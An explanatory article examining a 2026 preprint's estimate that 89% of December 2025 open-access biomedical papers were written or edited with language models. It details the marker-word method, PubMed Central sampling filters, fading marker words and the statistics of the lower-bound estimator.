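# The estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published in December 2025 were written or edited with language models

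## What the study found and which papers it counted

An estimated 89% of open-access biomedical papers published in December 2025 show signs of writing or editing with a large language model such as ChatGPT. Lena Holzwarth, Rita González-Márquez and Dmitry Kobak, of the universities of Tübingen and Ghent, made the estimate by tracking how often certain style words appear in the full texts of more than a million papers. They estimate the share at 52% for all of 2024 and 77% for all of 2025.

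The December figure has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 95%. This interval accounts for noise in the word counts and in the trend extrapolated from earlier years, but not for the possibility that the method itself is wrong.

The three authors submitted their preprint on 11 August 2026 to arXiv, a public repository where scientists post papers before journal publication. The PDF is dated 12 August. The result reached a wide audience through Nature's news report *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026), which appeared online on 20 August. Nature rounded the figure up from 89% in the headline.

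### What counts as LLM use

Holzwarth and colleagues count marker words, style words such as the famous "delves" that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These words can enter a paper in very different ways. A researcher in Seoul might write a paper in Korean and have ChatGPT translate it. Someone with serviceable English might ask for smoother grammar one paragraph at a time, or for an abstract cut to the journal's word limit. Another researcher might provide a table of results with a few notes and get back a complete Discussion section. In each case, the LLM supplies some of the wording, and it uses certain words more often than scientists writing unaided do.

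"LLM use" means any writing, editing or translating with an LLM in any part of a paper. Each paper counts once, however much of its text was involved. Monnerat (2026) noted in *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI*, a newsletter article published the day after Nature's report, that the method cannot distinguish a grammar fix from a ghostwritten discussion. The estimate therefore does not mean that machines wrote 89% of biomedical papers. It is equally consistent with nearly everyone using LLMs for light editing and with a large minority using them to write whole sections.

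The count probably misses some very light use of LLMs. If a researcher asks an LLM to check a page and it only moves two commas, the vocabulary doesn't change, so there is nothing to detect.

A translator or commercial editing service, rather than an author, may have used the LLM. Holzwarth and colleagues had only the published text, which would contain the same words in either case.

A lot of AI use in research falls outside the definition. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature and TBI Communications. Translation and summarisation were the most common uses, followed closely by manuscript writing and editing and by data analysis and modelling. A biologist who has an LLM write the analysis code but writes every sentence of the paper alone doesn't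 count as a user in the 89% estimate, and neither does one who uses an LLM only for literature searches. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) summarises a larger survey of 10,480 researchers. Nearly half reported frequent AI use for "information gathering and editing", but a word count could detect only the editing.

### Why a collection is easier to judge than a paper

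These estimates can't show whether an LLM was used on any particular paper. The preprint compares countries using a fixed set of marker words. At least one of these words appeared in 83% of papers from 2022, nearly all of which came out before ChatGPT existed. Finding one in a 2025 paper is therefore almost no evidence that an LLM was used on that paper.

Across the whole collection, the same words are very informative. The share of papers with none of them had dropped from 17% to 5% by 2025, which is too large a change to be due to chance in a collection of this size. Statisticians estimate excess deaths in a similar way. After a heatwave, they can say with some confidence that several hundred more people died than in a normal week, though for most of the deaths they can't say whether heat was the cause.

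The corpus is large enough that chance has little effect on word frequencies. If a share *q* of *n* papers contains a word, the standard error of that share is the square root of *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*, which is largest when *q* is one half. The corpus averages roughly 130,000 papers a year, so the standard error of a yearly frequency is at most about 0.14 percentage points. For an average month, with some 11,000 papers, it is at most about half a percentage point.

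Other groups have also estimated the share of writing done with language models across a large set of papers, without classifying individual texts. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a different statistical method to 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024.

Estimating how many papers contain the words because of LLMs requires knowing how many would have contained them anyway, which nobody can observe after November 2022. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a blog post by an editor of an astrophysics journal, quotes a September 2026 preprint on this problem in astronomy papers. According to the preprint, with hundreds of thousands of papers, the observed frequencies are "known almost exactly", but the frequency in a world without LLMs "can only be supplied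 by a model". Every estimate of this type, including the 89%, depends on such a model.

### PubMed Central and its open-access papers

The papers come from PubMed Central (PMC), which is easy to confuse with PubMed. One news feed ran Nature's headline with a summary line that described the December papers as "archived in PubMed". The US National Library of Medicine runs both. PubMed is a searchable index of more than 37 million citations and abstracts, and it holds no full articles. PMC, which opened in 2000, is a free archive of full texts and holds 11.8 million articles by its own count. About 3,000 journals deposit every issue in full, while others deposit only a selection, such as articles that the US National Institutes of Health funded.

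For this study, the difference between abstracts and full papers is how much text there is to search. The median abstract in the sample has 248 words, and the median full paper has 5,156. An author who used an LLM only on the Discussion would leave no trace in the PubMed abstract.

Researchers cannot mine all of PMC, because many of its articles are free to read but carry ordinary copyright. They can download and analyse in bulk mainly the PMC Open Access Subset, a collection of articles and preprints under Creative Commons or similar licences. Holzwarth and colleagues started from the snapshot of 23 January 2026, which contains papers dated up to 31 December 2025. It gave them 7,125,722 papers, each in its own structured file.

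They then removed papers in languages other than English, using language-detection software when a file did not state its language, and papers without a date. Next, they applied a much stricter filter, keeping only papers with Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion sections, the most common layout in the data. Journals title these sections in many ways, so they mapped the variants onto standard names ("Findings" and "Main results" became Results, "Experimental methods" became Methods) and joined sections that ended up with the same name. They treated an untitled opening section as the Introduction and discarded other untitled sections. Finally, they dropped any paper in which the abstract or any of the four sections was shorter than 250 characters (about 40 words).

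That left 1,602,404 papers, or 22% of the starting number. The results are based on the 1,194,287 of these that date from 2017 to 2025. The study includes papers from before ChatGPT to estimate how often the marker words would have appeared without it.

The study's code is public, but the data have moved. According to PubMed Central's *PMC Article Datasets*, the archive removed all its legacy bulk files in the week of 24 August 2026, about two weeks after the preprint appeared. The articles are still available through newer services, but anyone repeating the analysis may not get exactly the same papers as in the January snapshot.

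### What the filters leave out

The filter deserves some suspicion because it removes nearly four papers in five. It excludes editorials, letters, many case reports, and most narrative reviews, since the reviews have no Methods or Results of their own. It probably also excludes papers that combine Results and Discussion under one heading. The 89% is therefore an estimate for standard research articles, a narrower group than the "biomedical papers" in the headlines.

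It is hard to say whether leaving these papers out raises or lowers the estimate. Reviews consist almost entirely of prose like that in introductions and discussions, where the study finds more traces of LLMs than in methods sections, so adding them might well raise the estimate. Articles in subscription journals are mostly absent from the Open Access Subset unless their authors paid for an open licence or a funder required one, and the data don't show whether people who publish in these journals use LLMs more or less than everyone else. Wang (王, 2026) reported in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, an article for the newspaper *China Science Daily*, that researchers outside the team have also cautioned that the sample may not represent the whole scientific literature.

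Three very large journals also supply about 200,000 of the papers in the sample: *Scientific Reports* (8.1%), *Nature Communications* (4.7%) and *PLoS ONE* (3.9%). All three publish across the natural sciences, so the sample is not purely biomedical, and a change in how authors write for *Scientific Reports* alone would show in the overall figure. But more than four-fifths of the papers come from other journals, and no single journal could account for a figure as high as 89%.

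Geography may matter more, because LLM use differs a great deal between countries and the overall percentage depends partly on which countries' researchers publish in open-access journals. Among papers with a known country for the first author, the largest groups are from China (246,000) and the United States (208,178). A collection with fewer Chinese papers and more British ones would give a lower percentage even if no researcher behaved differently.

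Another 1.8% of the sample is preprints from servers such as bioRxiv and medRxiv, which are in PMC because some funders require it. When a journal later publishes the same work, PMC keeps both versions, so a few papers count twice, but preprints are too small a share of the sample to change the result much.

### What "December 2025" means

Much of the text in the December 2025 papers must have been written in the spring and summer of that year, or earlier, because biomedical papers commonly take several months to get through submission, peer review, revision and production. Authors could still have used an LLM during a late revision. The 89% is best read as an estimate of how people were writing around the middle of 2025, with the models available then.

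The same lag affects the whole series. Researchers submitted many of the papers published in 2023 before they had used ChatGPT, so the early part of the curve shows adoption later than it happened. If use was still growing in December 2025, the share would have been higher among manuscripts being written that month than among papers published that month, though not by much, since the published share was already estimated at 89%.

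Some of the dates are also approximate. When a file gave only a month, the authors used the first day of that month, which doesn't affect monthly counts. When it gave only a season, such as "Fall 2025", they used the first day of the season, so a paper published in November could be counted in an earlier month.

The December sample may also overrepresent journals that deposit articles in PMC immediately, many of them fully open-access. Publishers can hold back an article from PMC for a short period after publication, as the National Library of Medicine explains in its guide to the two databases, and the study used a snapshot taken barely three weeks after the end of December. Articles from journals that delay would be missing from the December count but present for earlier months. Finding out whether this affected the estimate would require rerunning the analysis on a later snapshot.

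## How the marker words were found and how they lose their signal

The 379 marker words behind the 89% estimate come from an earlier study of PubMed abstracts, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (*Science Advances*, July 2025). Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues compiled the list from abstracts published up to the end of 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues, who included Kobak and González-Márquez, reused it for papers from 2025.

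In many previous studies, researchers had ChatGPT write or revise abstracts, noted how the output differed from human prose, and looked for the same differences in published papers. The results of this method depend on the model and instructions the researchers chose, and nobody knows which ones scientists use. Kobak and colleagues instead searched published abstracts for words that had become more common than past trends would predict, and only afterwards classified them.

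### Measuring excess use

The approach is based on estimates of excess deaths. Kobak had published a dataset of such estimates for the Covid pandemic with Ariel Karlinsky in 2021.

The team took 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For every word and every year, they computed the share of abstracts containing the word at least once, so five uses of "crucial" in an abstract count the same as one. They ignored words shorter than four letters and treated "mask" and "masks" as different words. They also removed text that doesn't belong to the abstract, such as "How to cite this article" lines. If a journal started adding such a line in a particular year, it would look like a sudden change in how scientists write. The cleaning altered 286,744 abstracts.

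For 2024 they kept the 26,657 words that appeared in more than one abstract in 10,000 in both 2023 and 2024. They then extrapolated each word's frequency from 2021 and 2022. With q for the observed frequency and p_human for the expected one (the 2025 paper uses the letters the other way round), the rule is:

p_human(2024) = q(2022) + 2 × max{q(2022) − q(2021), 0}

To calculate a word's expected frequency in 2024, the team extended any rise from 2021 to 2022 at the same pace for two more years. If the word's frequency had fallen, they kept it at its 2022 level. For example, a word found in 2.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.1% in 2022 would be expected in 2.3% in 2024. A word that fell from 2.1% to 2.0% would be expected to stay at 2.0%, whereas a straight line would give 1.8%. Holding falling words level is cautious because it gives a smaller excess than a straight line would. The team left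 2023 out of the trend because LLMs might already have affected that year's abstracts.

They measured excess in two ways, as the ratio q / p_human and as the gap q − p_human. A word that goes from 0.1% of abstracts to 1% has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 percentage points. A word that goes from 50% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.2 but a gap of 10 points. The ratio is therefore better for finding rare words, and the gap for finding common ones.

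"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected in 2024, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. The share of abstracts containing some more ordinary words was also well above expected, by 5.2 percentage points for "potential", 4.1 for "findings" and 3.7 for "crucial".

Kobak and colleagues called a word an excess word if its gap was above 1 percentage point or its ratio was above a limit that was higher for rarer words. They set both limits so that most words in the years before Covid fell well below them. In 2024, 454 words qualified.

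### Why the 2024 words point to LLMs

Scientific vocabulary changes constantly, so a rise in some words is not by itself evidence of LLM use. Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation for every year from 2013. They found "ebola" at 9.9 times its expected frequency in 2015 and "zika" at 40.4 times in 2017, but no word had a gap above 1 point in any year from 2013 to 2019. During the Covid pandemic, words such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown" rose to more than 1,000 times their expected frequency, with gaps of up to 6 points, and the number of excess words peaked at 190 in 2021.

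The 2024 total of 454 words is more than twice the 2021 total. Both totals include different forms of the same word, so "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" count as four. Merging such forms leaves 343 words for 2024 and 180 for 2021.

The excess words of 2024 also differed in kind from those of the Covid years. The team sorted all 900 distinct excess words from 2013 to 2024 into content words, which depend on a paper's subject, and style words, which could appear in a paper on any subject, leaving doubtful cases out of both groups. They couldn't see which year each word had risen in, so they couldn't favour "style" for the 2024 words. In the Covid years, almost all the excess words were content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the 454 excess words were style words. Two-thirds of these were verbs and 14% were adjectives, whereas content words were mostly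 nouns.

A new disease or technique brings new nouns mainly to the papers about it. It is hard to think of a discovery that would make both cardiologists and plant geneticists start writing "underscoring" within two years. The list also includes "pivotal", "intricate", "showcasing" and "realm", which other researchers had identified by a different method, using text that they had an LLM generate.

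The words also started to appear together. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) measured how strongly the use of one suspected LLM term in a PMC paper correlated with the use of another. The correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from almost zero (0.032) in 2022 to 0.449 in 2024. A common source explains this better than each word coming into fashion separately, which would have spread the words through largely different papers.

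Marker words became more common in engineering papers too. According to *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, "underscore" appeared 24 times as often in 2023–2025 as earlier trends projected. Nine other marker words appeared 2.9 to 5.8 times as often as projected, while control words appeared 0.81 to 1.14 times as often. Use of many words outside the marker list also rose, so such a list captures only part of the change in style.

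Some of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. In *Delving Into PubMed Records*, Matsui (2025) collected 135 suspected LLM terms from 15 studies and tracked them in PubMed from 2000 to 2024, using 84 stock phrases of medical writing for comparison. By 2024, 103 of the 135 had risen far outside their usual range, while most of the stock phrases had not. But the average for the suspected terms had started rising in 2020. Matsui says translation and grammar tools such as DeepL and Grammarly may have contributed, though probably only slightly.

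The extrapolation carries any steady rise in a word's use forward, so it would overstate the excess only if that rise had been about to speed up anyway. That could be true of a few words, but it is unlikely to explain why hundreds of style words jumped at once.

### The 13.5% lower bound for 2024

Each word's gap gives a minimum for LLM use. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than it would have been without LLMs, authors must have used an LLM on at least 5.2% of all abstracts. The true share is higher because the gap leaves out LLM-edited abstracts that don't contain "potential" or would have contained it anyway.

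Kobak and colleagues took a set of words, found the share of abstracts with at least one of them, and subtracted the share they would have expected without LLMs. Adding up the gaps of individual words would not work, because an abstract that gained "potential", "findings" and "crucial" would count three times in those words' total of 13.0 points.

Choosing the set involves a trade-off. Every extra word catches more LLM-edited abstracts, but also more abstracts whose authors would have used the word unprompted. With enough common words in the set, nearly every abstract contains one, LLM or no LLM, and the gap shrinks towards zero. Testing every combination of 379 words would have taken far too much computing, so the team built two sets by simpler means:

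- **Rare words.** They took all style words below a certain frequency and varied that threshold until the gap was as large as possible. The best threshold was 2% of abstracts, which gave a set of 291 words and a gap of 13.6 points.
- **Common words.** They started from the style words with the largest individual gaps and adjusted the selection by hand. They ended up with "across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within", and a gap of 13.4 points.

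The average of the two is 13.5%, their lower bound for the share of 2024 abstracts that authors wrote or edited with an LLM. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so that is at least 200,000 papers. When the Covid literature peaked in 2021, the words "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars" had a combined gap of 6.9 points, about half the 2024 figure for LLMs.

Kobak and colleagues listed all 291 rare words in a February 2025 preprint of the study. Some are florid ("groundbreaking", "juxtaposed", "meticulously"), but others, such as "initially", "typically" and "varying", would not make a reader suspicious.

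The two sets have no words in common, and the team treats the estimates from them as independent. The close agreement between the estimates is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of words. It is weaker evidence that the baseline is right, because both estimates use the same abstracts and the same extrapolation from 2021 and 2022, and an error there would affect both.

The 13.5% figure is a lower bound for abstracts, and the true share could be far higher. Holzwarth and colleagues report much higher figures largely because they applied a different estimator to full papers.

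### How famous words fade

In March and April 2024, Weixin Liang and co-workers posted two papers that listed words LLMs overuse, including "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing". In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked these words in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. These words and "delve" became less common from April 2024, while "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also overuses, kept rising.

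Another group had attributed the fall to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta think that authors had read about the words and started avoiding them. The timing supports their explanation, since the fall began before the release and a new model would need time to show up in papers. The contrast between the words also fits their explanation. The two papers from Liang's group had 87 and 58 citations when Geng and Trotta checked, while their own 2024 paper naming "significant" had 11. Few authors would have known that "significant" was a marker, and the word is too ordinary to look suspicious.

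Writers can easily reduce a model's use of marker words by telling it to avoid them. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", the words became rarer in its output but didn't disappear.

Full texts show the same split. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched for 80 terms in 1.25 million articles from the open-access publisher MDPI. Thirty of the 80 became less common in 2025. A few, such as "thus", had been declining since 2021 and were probably never markers, but many had risen steeply up to 2024. For some of the words, the table gives the share of articles that contain each one.

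| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| meticulously | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 5.2% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| crucial | 29.8% | 30.0% | 41.7% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| underscore | 0.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| robust | 16.7% | 16.0% | 19.3% | 28.6% | 41.8% |
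| enhance | 28.1% | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

The words that are falling in use are still well above their old levels. "Delve" was about four times as common in 2025 as in 2021, and "intricate" about six times. Their reputation as signs of AI writing can't fully explain the fall, because people cite "underscore" as a sign almost as often as "delve", yet its share nearly doubled in 2025.

Changes in the models probably explain some of the difference. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had LLMs released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT. The newer models had stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Most of the models strongly favoured "furthermore", but GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, did not. In real arXiv abstracts, "furthermore" rose sharply and then returned to near its earlier trend. "Via" and "beyond" have appeared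 as new markers. Both started to exceed their expected frequency in paper titles in 2025, and newer models tend to use both in titles.

Authors can delete a marker word, or the models can stop producing it. Its count in published papers falls in either case, so the papers alone don't show which happened.

In some fields the decline has gone further. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed the full texts of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Marker words spiked around 2024 and then declined, and they conclude that a word list validated for one year has "a short shelf life". People who study how humans use computers may well have learned to spot LLM prose sooner than most clinicians. But Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, found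 a similar pattern in astronomy, where the marker excess more than halved between 2023 and 2026.

### What an ageing list does to an estimate for 2025

Suppose authors use an LLM on half of all papers, and a certain word appears in 30% of those papers and 10% of the rest. The word then appears in 20% of papers overall, a gap of 10 percentage points over the 10% expected without LLMs. If LLM use spreads to every paper, but authors and newer models bring the word's frequency in LLM-assisted papers down to 20%, the gap is still 10 points. Anyone tracking only this word would conclude that LLM use had levelled off, even though it had doubled.

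An ageing list of marker words therefore tends to make an estimate for 2025 too low and growth since 2024 look slower than it was. The list also lacks words that became markers only in 2025, which lowers the estimate further. Authors who never use LLMs may also lower it if they avoid "delve" so that nobody suspects them. The word then becomes rarer in human writing than the old trend predicts, which hides part of the excess.

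Holzwarth and colleagues checked whether the list still worked and found that almost all of the 379 words were more common in PMC abstracts in 2025 than in 2022. The team had selected the words using data up to 2024, so a chance peak in that year could not have produced the rise in 2025. But a word can lose half its excess after 2024 and still be above its 2022 level, as "delve" did at MDPI. The check therefore shows that the markers still carry a signal, but not how much that signal has weakened.

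The loss of signal is probably modest for full papers, because the estimate counts papers with at least one word from a large set, and a typical paper has about 5,000 words. An author who deletes every "delve" and "intricate" may still leave in an "additionally" or an "enhancing". Abstracts are much shorter, so the loss should matter more there.

The estimate could also be too high, because people who read a lot of LLM prose may start to write like it, and the papers they write without an LLM would then add to the excess. Holzwarth and colleagues write that it is "unclear which effect is stronger", this one or the avoidance of marker words, but they expect both to be small compared with the effect of direct LLM editing.

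One remedy is to choose new words each year. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, did this with 149,452 abstracts from the American Society of Civil Engineers, using the 2025 excess-vocabulary method. The common words that worked best for 2024 were "enhance", "employ", "address", "impact", "utilize" and "within". For 2025 they were "enhance", "offer", "demonstrate", "address" and "insight". Only two words stayed on the list, though chance affects the ranking more in a collection this small. The estimated share of LLM-influenced abstracts rose from 15.3% in 2024 to 26.9% in 2025, but these figures don't show how much the 2024 words would have missed in 2025.

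Another option is to use words that authors are unlikely to notice. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, picked 15 words whose growth had apparently not been slowed by the publicity of spring 2024. Their frequency rose by an average of 26% in 2023 and 86.6% in 2024. Gray also points to words that LLMs use less than people do. The 379-word list leaves these out because it contains only words that became more frequent. An author can find and replace "delve" in a few seconds, but it is much harder to add the words an LLM tends to omit and make them sound natural.

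## How word counts become a share of papers

The estimate needs two numbers for the marker words. The observed frequency, q, comes from counting, and the expected frequency, p_human, comes from extending a straight line.

### The line through 2018 to 2022

For a monthly figure such as the one for December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues took a word's frequency in each of the 60 months from January 2018 to December 2022. They fitted a line to these points by linear regression and extended it to the end of 2025. For yearly figures, they did the same with five yearly points. The line's value at a later date is p_human for that date.

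The worked example is "these", one of the most ordinary words on the list. The line predicted that 33% of abstracts published in December 2025 would contain it, but 50% did, a frequency gap of 17 percentage points.

A line fitted to five years of data depends less on any one odd year than the two-year line behind the earlier PubMed estimate. But the 2026 preprint doesn't mention the earlier rule of holding the line level for words whose use was falling, so the lines for those words keep falling, which lowers p_human and raises the estimate.

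### From a gap to a share

The gap leaves out LLM-assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. To correct for this, Holzwarth and colleagues treat the papers as a mixture of two groups. Let β be the share of papers on which authors used an LLM, and p_LLM the share of those papers that contain the word. Then:

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

The first term covers papers written without an LLM, which contain the word at the old rate. The second covers the LLM-assisted papers. Solving for β gives:

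β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

Nobody can observe p_LLM, because published papers don't come with reliable labels. Instead of estimating it from LLM-generated text, as other groups have done, Holzwarth and colleagues replace it with the highest value it could have, which is 1. That makes the denominator as large as possible and the result as small as possible:

β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

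For "these", this is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 0.25. Without LLMs, 67 of every 100 abstracts would have lacked the word, but only 50 lacked it in December 2025. Even if every abstract written or edited with an LLM contained "these", authors must have used LLMs on about a quarter of abstracts to produce that drop.

LLMs don't use "these" in every abstract, so 25% is far too low as an estimate. Using a larger set of words, the preprint estimates 68% for abstracts in the same month. If that is right, the mixture equation implies that "these" appears in about 58% of LLM-assisted abstracts, not the assumed 100%.

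### Why a set of words gives a tighter bound

The bound gets closer to the true share as p_LLM approaches 1. No single word brings p_LLM close to 1, but counting every paper that contains at least one word from a set can.

Suppose, as an invented example, that authors use an LLM on half of all papers. Each marker word appears in 5% of papers written without an LLM and 15% of those written with one, and the words occur independently of one another. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column gives the bound when the line's estimate of p_human is one percentage point too low.

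| Words in the set | p_human | p_LLM | q | Gap | Bound | Bound with p_human 1 point too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 40.1 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| 20 | 64.2 | 96.1 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| 40 | 87.1 | 99.8 | 93.5 | 6.4 | 49.4 | 53.1 |
| 80 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.8 | 50.0 | 68.9 |

The gap is largest for the set of 10 words and then shrinks, while the bound keeps rising towards the true value of 50%. But with 80 words, a one-point error in p_human changes the result from 50% to 69%, and an equal error in the other direction makes it negative. A good set therefore has enough words to catch almost every LLM-assisted paper, but few enough that a fair number of unassisted papers contain none of them.

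In real papers, marker words tend to occur together, so each new word adds fewer papers than in this example, and the bound rises more slowly.

The correction makes a large difference. Lee (2026), *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, applied both methods to abstracts from Korean journals, choosing the words in one half of the journals and measuring them in the other. The gap gave estimates of 20.6% for 2025 and 33.0% for January to August 2026. The estimator from the biomedical preprint gave 41.9% and 72.1%, about twice as high.

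### How the authors choose the threshold

Holzwarth and colleagues built their sets the way the earlier study built its set of rare words, by including every marker word whose 2024 frequency was below a threshold T. They tried 19 thresholds, 12 spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale and the rest between 0.03 and 0.7, where they expected the best results. For each threshold, they computed q, p_human and the bound from the 2025 data, using the yearly regression. They discarded any threshold that gave a standard error above 0.025 or a p_human of 0.999 or more, then picked the remaining threshold with the highest bound.

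The team set a separate threshold for each section of a paper and for the full text, because a set of words that suits a 250-word abstract would be far too large for a 5,000-word paper. They used the 2025 thresholds for every other year and for the monthly figures. This keeps each set of words constant over time, but the limit on the standard error therefore applies only to 2025 as a whole. For full papers, the standard error is 0.02 for 2025, 0.03 for December 2025 and 0.05 for 2023.

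The choice of threshold T affects the estimate considerably. To compare countries, the team needed one set of words that would work for all of them, so they went two steps down their list of thresholds, which gave 251 words. For all full papers from 2025, the same method gives an estimate of 68% with this set and 77% with the set that ranked first.

Some difference is expected because a smaller set gives a looser bound. But the selected set's standard error of 0.02 is close to the limit of 0.025, and the theory doesn't specify that limit. A limit of 0.015 or 0.04 might have led to a different threshold. Picking the highest of several noisy values also tends to select one that is too high.

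### Counting the papers without markers

There is a simpler way to see what the estimator does. If the bound is taken as the estimate, the formula can be rearranged to:

1 − β = (1 − q) / (1 − p_human)

Here 1 − q is the share of papers that contain none of the marker words, and 1 − p_human is the share that would have contained none without LLMs. The estimate therefore depends on how much the share of papers without marker words has shrunk.

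For example, using the 251-word set from the country comparison, the preprint reports a q of 0.95 and an estimated share of 0.68 for 2025. It doesn't report p_human, but the formula implies a value of about 0.84. (This calculation and those that follow from it are not in the preprint and use its rounded figures.) Without language models, about 16% of papers would therefore be expected to contain no marker words, but only 5% contained none.

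The method assumes that every LLM-assisted paper contains a marker, so it counts every marker-free paper as unassisted. If 16% of unassisted papers are marker-free, and 5 of every 100 papers are marker-free, then about 31 of those 100 are unassisted (5 / 0.16). The other 69 are LLM-assisted, which matches the reported 68% apart from rounding.

By the same logic, the 89% estimate means that papers with no marker words were 11% as common in December 2025 as the line predicted. The estimate comes from the small minority of papers that contain none of the words in the set in some 5,000 words of text.

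### Treating the highest bound as the estimate

The result so far is a minimum. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), the first version of the PubMed study, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues could only argue informally that true LLM use was higher. They thought it was probably closer to the highest minimums they had found in any field, country or journal, where authors might be disguising it least.

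Holzwarth and colleagues use the highest bound as their estimate. They observe that this bound usually occurs where q is close to 1. Since LLM-assisted papers contain markers more often than papers overall, p_LLM must then also be close to 1, as the formula assumes. When they tested the procedure on simulated papers, they recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because "close to 1" has to be judged against the gap between p_human and 1. In the country comparison, p_human is already 0.84. Since q is 0.95, p_LLM could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1. The estimated share of LLM-assisted papers is 69% if p_LLM is 1, 79% if it is 0.98, and 100% if it is 0.95. The method works only if LLM-assisted papers are marker-free far less often than unassisted ones, and a high q alone doesn't guarantee that.

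How often LLM-assisted text contains a marker word depends on what the LLM did. Lee measured this for 47 Korean marker words by having several models produce abstracts. When the models wrote abstracts of normal length from a title, 61% to 70% contained at least one of the words. When they rewrote a real abstract as if it were a rough draft, 40% to 48% did. When they only polished it, 26% to 35% did, compared with 24% of the original abstracts.

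These differences greatly change the result. In real Korean abstracts from 2026, 60.1% contained one of the 47 words and 27.0% would have been expected to. With p_LLM set to 1, the formula gives a share of 45%. With the values measured for abstracts written from a title, it gives 77% to 97%. With the values for rewriting or polishing, the share is above 100% or too unstable to calculate, so neither rewriting nor polishing alone could have produced the 2026 vocabulary.

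A full biomedical paper is much longer than a Korean abstract and gives an LLM many more chances to use a marker, so p_LLM should be much closer to 1. But if many authors use LLMs only to fix grammar, some of their papers will still contain no markers, and the method will count them as unassisted, making the estimate too low. For December 2025, it could be too low by at most 11 percentage points, because the estimate is already 89%.

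Another assumption pushes the estimate up. The mixture equation uses the same p_human for papers written without an LLM as for the whole collection. That is correct only if the people who avoid LLMs would have used marker words about as often as those who adopted them, but the preprint's data suggest that the people who avoid LLMs would have used them more often. In 2022, 92% of papers from countries where most people speak English natively contained a marker from the 251-word set, compared with 79% of papers from other countries, where LLM use is now far higher.

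The preprint estimates the 2025 share at 37% for the first group and 72% for the second. Averaging these according to the number of papers in each group gives 61%. Putting the two groups' papers together first and then applying the formula gives 67%, close to the 68% that the preprint reports for the whole collection. The higher result comes entirely from pooling. Papers from the second group make up 68% of the total but about 86% of those expected to be marker-free, and the formula weights them accordingly. (The group sizes cover 2017 to 2025, so the weights for 2025 alone may be somewhat different.)

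The same thing can happen within a country if researchers who are less comfortable in English used fewer marker words before and use LLMs more now. So the correction for p_human may not give a lower bound, although the plain frequency gap still does if the line is right. The upward bias should be smaller in December 2025, because it disappears as LLM use in every group approaches 100%.

### What an error in the line does

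Nobody can check the line directly, and an error in it would change the result. In the country comparison, a p_human of 84% gives an estimated share of 69%. A value of 85% would give 67%, and 83% would give 71%, so each percentage point of error in p_human moves the estimate by about two points in the opposite direction.

A small error in p_human is multiplied by (1 − β) / (1 − p_human). For the country comparison, that is 0.32 / 0.16, or 2. The multiplier shrinks as LLM use grows, but it increases as p_human approaches 100%, which makes very large sets unreliable.

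The preprint doesn't give p_human for the 89% figure, but it must be higher than the p_human for countries because the set of words is larger. If the line gives 95% and the true value is 96%, the estimate should be 86% instead of 89%. If the line gives 98% and the true value is 99%, the estimate should be 78%.

For the true share of papers written or edited with language models to be only 50%, rather than 89%, the line would have to overstate the expected share of marker-free papers by a factor of about 4.5. That is a large relative error, but it can be small in percentage points when the expected share is small. If the line predicts that 5% of papers would be marker-free, the true value would have to be about 1.1%. If it predicts 2%, the true value would have to be about 0.4%, a difference of only 1.6 points.

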